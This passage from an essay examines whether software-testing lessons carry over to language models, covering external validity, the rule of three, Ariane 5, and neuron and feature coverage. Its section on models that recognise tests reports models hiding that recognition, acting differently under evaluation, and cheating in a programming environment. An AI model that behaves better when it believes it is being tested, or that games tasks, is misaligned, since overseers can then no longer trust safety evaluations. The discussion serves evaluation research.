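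### Whether the circle is a problem

Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, thinks philosophers have made too much of the circle. On this view, we already know the conditions for a good prediction about a new setting, some of these predictions are deductive, and it is a mistake to demand that they break the circle. The transport formula's predictions are deductive because they follow by algebra from the diagram and the data. If such a prediction turns out wrong, and sampling error is not the cause, at least one of the assumptions must have been wrong.

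This sort of deduction needs more assumptions than people usually state. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, imagine a laboratory that sends reminders to people due for jury service. Postcards that threaten a fine raise attendance by 10% in one Californian county and have no effect in a richer county next door. The laboratory infers that affluence weakens the threat, but the postcards may have worked in the first county because they had more text, not because of the threat. The experiment was sound, but the researchers may have misnamed the cause. The same could happen with code review if most of the benefit came from programmers rereading their own work before a colleague saw it.

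Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, raises a different objection, which is that knowing which assumptions would justify a prediction doesn't supply the evidence for them. If researchers learn so much about the target from that evidence that the original experiment no longer affects their conclusion, they haven't extrapolated. Khosrowi treats this as a matter of degree. Researchers can ask how much their conclusion, or their confidence in it, would change if the original experiment had come out differently.

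Marcellesi's position is hard to fault if the only goal is a correct prediction, because a prediction doesn't get worse when some of the evidence for it turns out to be unnecessary. But redundancy does matter when deciding which studies to fund, or whether lessons from conventional software transfer. If engineers learn everything they need by studying the model, they may well be right to use the practice, but the lesson from conventional software hasn't contributed to their justification for using it.

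### Starting from the target

In *Against external validity*, Julian Reiss (2018) argues against asking whether a finding is externally valid, because the question encourages researchers to establish a claim about some other system first, when they could ask directly what evidence a claim about the target needs. He blames this habit on an excessive faith in randomised experiments, which leads people to prefer a good experiment on the wrong system to weaker evidence about the right one.

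A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the best available study of the target would make a claim about it 70% probable, and the inference from source to target is 85% reliable. Studying the source instead is worthwhile only if 0.85*q* is greater than 0.7, where *q* is the probability of the claim about the source, so *q* must be above 82%. If the inference were less than 70% reliable, no experiment on the source could be good enough. The inference from conventional programs to language models may often be that unreliable.

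But the calculation treats the two kinds of evidence as alternatives, when researchers can use both. It also omits the possibility that the claim is true of the target but false of the source. Both omissions understate the value of evidence from elsewhere.

Reiss proposes starting instead with a hypothesis about the target. Researchers then ask what they should expect to observe if it is true, and which observations would rule out other explanations. Evidence from elsewhere can still suggest what to look for. For example, vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, gave rats and mice an extremely rare liver cancer called angiosarcoma. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Alcohol or hepatitis could have explained an increase in ordinary liver cancer, but probably not in angiosarcoma. The animal experiments made the hypothesis more specific, and the human cases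 supported it.

This approach is less useful when people have to decide before they can collect such evidence. Human evidence that a substance causes cancer, for example, comes only after people have developed the disease. Reiss accepts that the International Agency for Research on Cancer sometimes moves a substance from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic because of animal evidence, but finds that this happens very rarely.

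### Code review for a team that trains models

A hypothetical team trains language models and has never used code review. Some of its changes edit the training program, which is conventional software. Others alter the training data, for example by adding 100,000 documents. The team reads about an experiment in which review greatly reduced failures in conventional projects. Should it start reviewing both kinds of change?

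Following Cartwright, the team would ask what review contributes and what it needs in order to work. It needs faults that are visible in the text, a reviewer who has enough time and knows what the change is for, and an author who acts on the comments. Edits to the training program can probably meet all these conditions. The new documents can't, because no reviewer has time to read them all, and reading them wouldn't show how they would alter the model's behaviour. The team should also watch for the problem that arose in California. If review takes its best engineers away from supervising training, failures could increase even though each review helps.

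Using Steel's method, the team would examine the stage most likely to differ, which is whether reviewers spot the faults. It could take some old changes, plant known faults in them, and count how many the reviewers find. This might take a few days and would not require training a model. If reviewers found eight in ten of the faults in code and one in ten of those in data, the team would have a good idea of where to use review. The original experiment would still matter because it provides the evidence that catching faults this way prevents failures. But planted faults would test only one way review could prevent failures. Authors may also be more careful when they know a colleague will check their work.

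Khosrowi's point about bed nets applies here too. The team's records contain no reviewed changes, so they can't show how review would go. The engineers could say whether they would examine a sample of the documents or simply approve them, but they might overestimate their diligence.

On Marcellesi's view, the team could state its assumptions in a diagram and calculate from them. If reviewers catch each kind of fault as often as in the source, and the kinds are equally likely to cause failures, the team can re-weight the source's results. The planted faults would partly test these assumptions, and it wouldn't matter if they made the original experiment unnecessary.

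Reiss would have the team first estimate how many of its own past failures a reviewer could have prevented. The team could then choose at random which changes get reviewed. If review works because people see faults, coding errors should become rarer among reviewed changes, while faults in the data stay about as common. If both kinds of fault fell equally in reviewed and unreviewed changes, the team's growing experience would be the likelier explanation.

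None of the five would let the team assume that the reduction found in conventional projects will carry over, and all would have reason to treat code and data separately. They differ over what the team should do first, and the best choice depends largely on the cost of a trial. If review cut the failure rate from 10% to 3.4%, as in the invented example, a trial would need about 450 changes to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If review cut the rate only to 7.6%, the trial would need about 4,400. A large team might make enough edits to its training program for the smaller trial, in which case it should follow Reiss and measure the effect directly. But some failures appear only after a full training run, and few teams could afford hundreds of those. For such failures, checking support factors and planting faults may be the best the team can do.

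The team might also try to supply the missing support factor for data by training two small models, one with the new documents and one without, and showing reviewers how the models' answers differ. It would then have to ask whether faults in a small model predict faults in a large one, which is another problem of extrapolation.

### Five questions for each practice

These positions lead to five questions about any practice that engineers want to carry over from conventional software to learned systems:

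1. How good is the evidence that the practice had the claimed effect in conventional software? If it is poor, there may be no lesson to carry over.
2. By what mechanism did it work? The answer should identify the part of the practice that did the work, which may not be the part that gave it its name.
3. Which support factors does that mechanism need? Engineers may never have listed them, because conventional programs nearly always have them.
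4. Which of these factors are missing in learned systems, and can engineers supply them? If none are missing, the lesson may carry over as it stands or after re-weighting. If some are, it needs a redesign or fails.
5. Has anyone measured the effect in learned systems? A good measurement outweighs a prediction from the other four answers. But companies replace their models often, and a result from last year's model is itself a finding from another setting, so engineers still need to know why the practice worked.

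## Testing to show that failures are rare

Engineers test a program both to find faults they can fix and to show that the finished product seldom fails. For the second purpose, they rely on simple statistics. If a program passes enough trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably low. They need more trials to show a lower rate.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of its inputs. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs so many trials that a program failing at rate *p* would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

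(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So 300 trials without a failure support a claimed failure rate of 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%.

The rule also applies to hours of running time. The most commonly quoted requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Three billion hours without such a failure would be enough to support that claim, but that is about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

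In 1993, two pairs of researchers argued that nobody could establish such rates by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would have to run it for over a million years to see one failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the aircraft requirement isn't absurd in itself, because it corresponds to roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

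They also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion about a program, the chance that it survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). For that observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer who already had good reason to trust the program could be more confident, but the extra confidence would have to come from evidence other than the test.

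Fixing faults during testing doesn't help much, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the failure-free hours from before a fix to those from after it.

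Some software is very reliable. Telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this from running many copies for a long time, not from tests before release.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, below which testing was useless, though later authors often credited them with one. They said the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can practically gather. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. As the number of trials stops being the obstacle, they argued, it matters more whether the test equipment works correctly and can distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

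### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three depends on three assumptions. Trials must be independent, so that each one adds new information. The system must stay the same during the test and afterwards. The inputs must come from the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions the system will meet in real use. Testers also need a way to detect failures.

The refund program from the first section shows why the choice of inputs matters. It gives the wrong answer only on day 30. If testers draw purchase dates at random from the previous three weeks, the program will pass a million trials, and the rule will give a failure rate below 3 in a million. That figure is correct for customers who return within three weeks, but it places no limit on the failure rate for customers who return later.

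The European Space Agency lost the first Ariane 5 rocket to a problem of this kind on 4 June 1996, when it veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's movements. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

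One routine in that software aligned the system before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The active unit and its backup, which ran identical software, both shut down. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

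The engineers had looked for this type of fault and identified seven variables that might cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin kept the values in range. One of those three, horizontal velocity, stayed in range on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

In terms of the transport formula, this was a failure of positivity. No Ariane 4 flight had reached the velocities that triggered the failure, so re-weighting the Ariane 4 record could not have revealed the problem, and a thousand more successful flights would only have made people more confident. One test with the right inputs would have revealed it. When investigators later ran the software in a simulation with the actual Ariane 5 trajectory, it failed as it had in flight. Before the launch, the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out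 of the system's specification. They had also replaced the real units with a software model in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified.

### Clean prompts and harmful answers

Companies test language models in much the same way. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, many of which ask for something harmful, and testers count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the arithmetic above to eight such suites. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. At a rate of 0.1%, 2,995 prompts are needed, but the largest suite has 2,100. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, without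 giving a harmful answer.

For rare harms, Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either *p*, which is too high, or half of *p*, which is acceptable. A clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

A run with no failures cuts those odds by at least half only if *np*/2 is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, *p* must therefore be at least about 1.4 in 100,000.

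This is a lenient standard. By the rule of three, 100,000 prompts without a failure would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. The budget is also an assumption. A company that runs its own model could probably run ten million prompts, but it would have more trouble making them independent. Benchmarks often include many prompts made from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. A set of 520 such prompts provides about as much information as 153 independent ones.

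Testers can also count the wrong thing. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users would want to know the rate per response, since responses are what they receive.

The testing also requires a stable system, but companies replace their models often. Even a new instruction in the system prompt can change a model's behaviour, as Anthropic found when it told Claude Code to be less wordy. Strictly speaking, testing has to start again after each such change. For conventional code, an engineer can sometimes keep part of the old evidence by showing that a change in one module can't affect another. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a change to a model's weights.

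### From the benchmark to real use

A large enough sample is only one of Kaur's three conditions for a useful safety test. The test prompts must also represent those the model will receive in use. Finally, a good result must generalise beyond the prompts tested, since a model may have learned to refuse certain phrasings while still answering the same request in the past tense or in another language.

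To check whether benchmarks represent real use, Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is expected because most users don't ask for anything harmful, and the benchmarks are supposed to imitate those who do. It is hard to tell whether the imitation is good, because there is no large public collection of real attacks.

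Red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to make it misbehave, may overcome the shortage of prompts. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. Kaur argues that they should instead measure how well the attack distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe.

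The trial here is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each a response to the last answer, has run one trial. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers must try it on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

### Models that recognise a test

A refund program gives the same answer whether a customer or a tester enters the date. Testing relies on this consistency, which language models may lack because they can often distinguish tests from real use.

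In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests without being asked, although a model could also have hidden some of its ability.

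Models don't always say so when they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute figures that Anthropic published in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Recognition had risen, but anyone who relied on the transcripts alone would have concluded that it had fallen.

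Neither figure shows whether the model behaved differently. This matters because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway is as easy to test as a refund program. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently.

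Other experiments have found large effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes how a model's own values can bias its answers. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell for almost all the models they tried. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a programming environment that tempts them to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding a line that identified it as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is unlikely to be chance.

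Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. In both, an agent working on a long task came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being evaluated did not change their scores significantly, but telling them the correct purpose of the test and telling them an incorrect one moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

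This may partly explain why the other results disagree. The added lines in *Value Leakage* and in peralice's experiment both announced a test of behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. If so, testers should find out not only whether a model recognises a test, but also what it thinks the test is about.

### How recognition biases a failure rate

In this invented example, a model fails on 1% of inputs in real use and never mistakes a user for a tester. During testing, it recognises 80% of trials as tests. It fails on those at some other rate *a* and on the remaining 20% at the usual 1%, so the testers will observe a failure rate of 0.8*a* + 0.2 × 1%.

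| Failure rate in recognised tests | Observed failure rate | Chance that 299 trials are all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 43% |
| 1% (no change in behaviour) | 1% | 5% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 0.04% |

By the rule of three, a model with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 prompts without a failure. If the model fails on only 0.1% of the prompts it recognizes as tests, and its observed failure rate drops to 0.28% as a result, that chance rises to 43%. A larger test would not correct the estimate. With a million trials, the testers would know the observed rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, but it would still be 0.28% instead of 1%. In the last row, where recognition makes the model do worse, the testers would reject a model that fails less often in use than in the test.

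If the testers knew which trials the model had recognised, they could discard those and use the remaining 20%, which fail at the correct rate. This is re-weighting, with recognition as the feature that differs between test and use. It works only if some trials go unrecognised, those trials otherwise resemble real use, and the testers can sort the trials reliably. The model's own remarks are too unreliable for this if it identifies 80% of tests but mentions only 2.3%. Internal measurements may be better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Such classifiers do well above chance but would still put many trials in the wrong group.

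Researchers can also build tests from real use. Li and colleagues discuss a method in which researchers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The inputs then come from the operational profile, and the prompts look less artificial. But how test-like a conversation looked still depended on which company's model had originally taken part, even after the researchers had replaced the last nine messages.

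### Volkswagen's test detector

Conventional software can detect tests too. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, emitting up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

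More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, so Volkswagen's regulators faced the same problem as someone testing a language model. The difference is that people had deliberately written Volkswagen's detector as instructions, so investigators could look for it in the code, and engineers could remove it and check that it was gone.

A model learns to recognise tests during training, usually without anyone intending it, and probably through the same skill at reading context that makes it useful. Engineers therefore have no separate piece of code to delete, though they can sometimes suppress the effect. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the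 behaviour into the model themselves, they knew what success would look like. If the model had picked up the habit in ordinary training, they would have had to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use to know whether the adjustment had worked.

### Verdict

The arithmetic carries over to AI unchanged, since the rule of three holds for any series of independent trials on a stable system. The whole lesson carries over to the conventional code around a model, which needs to be tested on realistic inputs, just as Ariane 5's software did.

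For the model itself, whether the lesson carries over depends on the kind of failure. Some failures, such as muddling two dates in a refund request, probably don't depend on whether the model recognises a test. The lesson carries over to these failures after re-weighting, if the testers know what users ask and the tests include every important kind of request.

The verdict is undetermined for failures that a model may avoid, or commit, because it recognises a test. Applying test results to real use requires assuming that the model behaves the same way in both. More trials of the same test can't support that assumption, because a model that violates it can produce the same clean record as one that satisfies it. Only a comparison with real use can tell them apart. Hsu and Arnesen made that comparison and found the assumption false for all six of their models.

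## Measuring how much of a system the tests have exercised

If testers of the refund program draw purchase dates only from the previous three weeks, no test reaches the code that turns late customers away. The testers could find this gap with a coverage tool, which records which parts of a program run during the tests and lists the parts that don't. They wouldn't need to know anything about when customers return goods. Nobody has seen how the listed code behaves, so testers can use the list to decide where to look next.

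### Statements, branches and conditions

Suppose the shop decides to accept customers who have lost the receipt but paid by card, since it can look up the payment. The program now pays a refund if this decision comes out true:

in time AND (receipt OR card)

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that the tests run. In a program that decides whether to give a refund, one successful refund may be enough to reach 100%. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the decision is false and the program skips the refund. Two test customers would be enough for this, one who is in time and has both a receipt and a card payment, and one who is late and has neither.

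Those two tests would miss a programmer's slip of typing AND in place of OR. The faulty program demands both a receipt and a card payment, but it still pays the first customer and refuses the second. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is stricter. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. Four tests achieve this here:

| Test | In time | Receipt | Card | Correct result |
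|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | refund |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no refund |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no refund |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | refund |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the date, 1 and 3 only in the receipt, and 3 and 4 only in the card. The faulty program fails tests 1 and 4.

Aviation standards require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software on an aircraft. Testing every combination of conditions would be more thorough, but a decision with 20 conditions has over a million combinations, while engineers can usually achieve MC/DC with 21 tests. Aviation engineers write their tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If the tests didn't reach some of the code, a test or requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

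Tests that achieve full MC/DC can still miss errors. A program that wrongly refuses refunds on day 30 passes all four tests if the testers use day 10 and day 40. If the programmer forgot the card rule, the code contains no card condition, so the tool won't report that a test for it is missing.

### Whether higher coverage means better tests

The best-known doubts about coverage come from Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. To measure how well each subset found faults, they used a tool to make small changes to the programs, such as negating a condition, and counted how many of the altered programs, called mutants, failed at least one test.

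In four of the five programs, subsets with higher coverage caught a larger share of the mutants in the code they ran, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.84. But larger subsets tend to both cover more code and catch more mutants. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation was generally low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Branch coverage and a measure similar to MC/DC predicted the results no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the aviation rule may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

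Their data don't fully support that suggestion. Their subsets rarely reached the very high coverage at which the aviation rule applies, and some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter only at that level. The subsets were also random, whereas developers can use a coverage report to decide which test to write next.

Other results are more favourable to coverage. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) that statement coverage was the best predictor of caught mutants across a large set of open-source projects. Kochhar and colleagues studied two large systems and found that coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one and strongly in the other, according to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with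 Their Effectiveness?* (2026) examined tests written by language models. Coverage gave little indication of which of a model's test suites caught more mutants, but some indication of which models wrote better suites, even when the suites were the same size.

One reason for the mixed record is that a test can run a line without checking the result. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites Zhang and Mesbah's finding that the number of assertions, which are statements that check a result, correlates strongly with test effectiveness. The lesson from conventional software is therefore that coverage can reveal gaps in the tests, but even high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good.

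### Neuron coverage

Researchers who tried to apply coverage to neural networks immediately faced the problem that a few tests run nearly all of a network's code. A network consists of layers of small units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number called its activation. The code for this arithmetic is short, and much the same code runs for every input.

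*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold *t* in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (number of covered neurons) / (number of neurons)

On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full standard test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Neuron coverage could therefore differ between test sets where code coverage did not, and *DeepXplore* treated this as evidence that it was the better measure of thoroughness. But properties unrelated to thoroughness also differ between test sets, so the comparison didn't establish that covering more neurons finds more faults.

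Many variants followed. Some divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections that tests reach, while others count activations outside the range seen in training. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) designed four measures modelled on MC/DC.

The early evidence for these coverage measures relied on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Adding such inputs to a test set tended to raise its coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered a different explanation for this apparent success. Its preliminary study found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse there. Coverage-guided tools had probably found faults because they were searching for adversarial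 examples, and coverage itself may have contributed little.

A year later, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger experiment on eight networks that classified images or steered a car. The researchers modified two standard methods for making adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards more even activations, which raises neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test suites, most with different settings, and made 64 comparisons between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. In one suite of handwritten digits, which began with equal numbers of each digit, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images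 as an 8.

Part of the negative result may come from the method. An attack that has to pursue two goals will usually do worse at the first, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. But this doesn't explain why strong positive correlations were so rare if coverage tracked faults. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) instead retrained networks on tests generated by a coverage-guided tool. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they found that coverage rose without a matching improvement in the networks.

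### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this work was on images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models from 2018 to 2023, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. At a threshold of 0.5, 5,000 ordinary inputs covered 99.9% of BERT's neurons and 60% of Llama-2's. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced Llama-2's coverage to 37%, with the same model and the same tests. No fact about the model determines which threshold is right.

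Ren and colleagues' main experiment separated the effect of errors on coverage from the effect of novelty. They misspelled or reworded inputs until the model misclassified them, then made a second set with similar changes that left its answers correct. If coverage detects faults, the first set should raise it much more than the second. In models of Llama-2's type, one measure rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing inputs and by 21.6 with the harmless ones. The average difference across all measures and models was about 0.3 points. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester. The method may understate them somewhat because it averaged each neuron's activation over the whole input, which would hide a brief spike at a single word.

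Coverage did better as a guide for generating tests. Out of 10,000 randomly altered inputs, 1,589 caused errors. Keeping the inputs that raised basic neuron coverage and altering them further produced 1,604 errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using three measures together produced 2,045, which is 29% more than random changes and probably not due to chance. So coverage may be useful for deciding what to try next even when the percentage itself means little. These tests mostly involved classifying short texts, so it is unknown whether the gain would hold in a current model that writes long answers or runs programs.

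Ren and colleagues also found that more varied test suites had higher coverage in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification. They made the less varied suites by taking a small sample of inputs and altering each many times. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) had already criticised this approach in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, because inputs that look like near-copies to a person may be quite different to the network. They add that coverage is not the same as variety or the ability to find faults. A suite made up entirely of odd cases can be varied and find many faults, yet have low coverage because it leaves most normal behaviour untested.

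### What a branch separates

A programmer writes a branch because two kinds of case need different treatment. Every late customer goes through the same few instructions, so if the program correctly refuses one, it will probably refuse the next, and one test can stand for many cases. The day-30 fault shows that this inference can fail, but it holds often enough that an unexecuted branch is worth a tester's attention. The support factor for code coverage is that the program's parts divide its behaviour into groups of similar cases.

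A language model uses nearly the whole network to answer almost any prompt. A harmless question and a dangerous one pass through the same layers and may push many of the same neurons over the threshold, while small differences in the activations determine what the model writes. Recording which neurons the tests have reached therefore doesn't distinguish tested behaviour from untested behaviour. Some models send each word fragment through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts, and testers could count how many experts the tests have used. But the routing is learned in training, and nobody designed each expert to handle one kind of case in one way.

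Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, covering each one in a test wouldn't be enough. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing both would cover both neurons, but the tester wouldn't learn what the car does when only one is present.

Kim and colleagues examined a leading attempt to measure coverage without separate units, which scores a test suite by how widely the activations spread. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so measured coverage falls even though the suite has grown. The measure's designers therefore ignored tests that lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.4%. The score also has no maximum,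 so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Better units from interpretability research

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, may be able to supply better units than neurons. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes as follows. It takes the list *h* of activations at one layer, turns it into a much longer list *z*, and then rebuilds the original from it:

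z = f(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so that ĥ is close to *h* while most entries of *z* are zero. Each entry is a "feature", and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to gift cards. A tester could then list the features that no test had activated, much as a coverage tool lists unexecuted branches. *Less is Enough* (2026) already defines coverage over such features, but uses it to generate varied data, not to test for safety.

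These features may not be the model's own units. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues titled "Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites another paper. According to its title, autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Two teams could therefore run the same tests on the same model and report different coverage, whereas in a conventional program both teams can count the same branches in the code.

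Combinations are also hard to test. A model might handle questions about medicines, children and fiction well separately, but give a dangerous dose when a prompt combines all three. MC/DC handles combinations because the programmer has written down which conditions belong to the same decision. Nobody has such a list for a model, and 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs and over 160 billion triples.

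An experiment like Inozemtseva and Holmes's could show whether feature coverage works. Researchers would train many copies of a model, each with a different known fault, such as giving wrong refund advice whenever a customer mentions a gift card. They would fix the list of features in advance, draw thousands of test suites of equal size, and check whether suites with higher coverage exposed more of the faults. The result would have to hold for a second autoencoder, and coverage would have to predict how many faults a suite exposes better than a simple measure of prompt variety does. Kim and colleagues recommend using many types of fault, ideally including real ones, because a coverage measure may respond only to the type its designers had in mind.

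Researchers could also check the support factor directly. They would take a prompt that the model handles correctly, find others that activate the same features, and see whether the model handles those correctly too. If it usually did, one test could again represent many cases.

### Verdict

Code coverage applies unchanged to the conventional software around a model, with its usual limits. In the Claude Code bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning, a coverage report could have shown whether any test resumed an idle session. But a test that resumed one and stopped after one turn would have run the clearing code without revealing that it ran again on the next turn.

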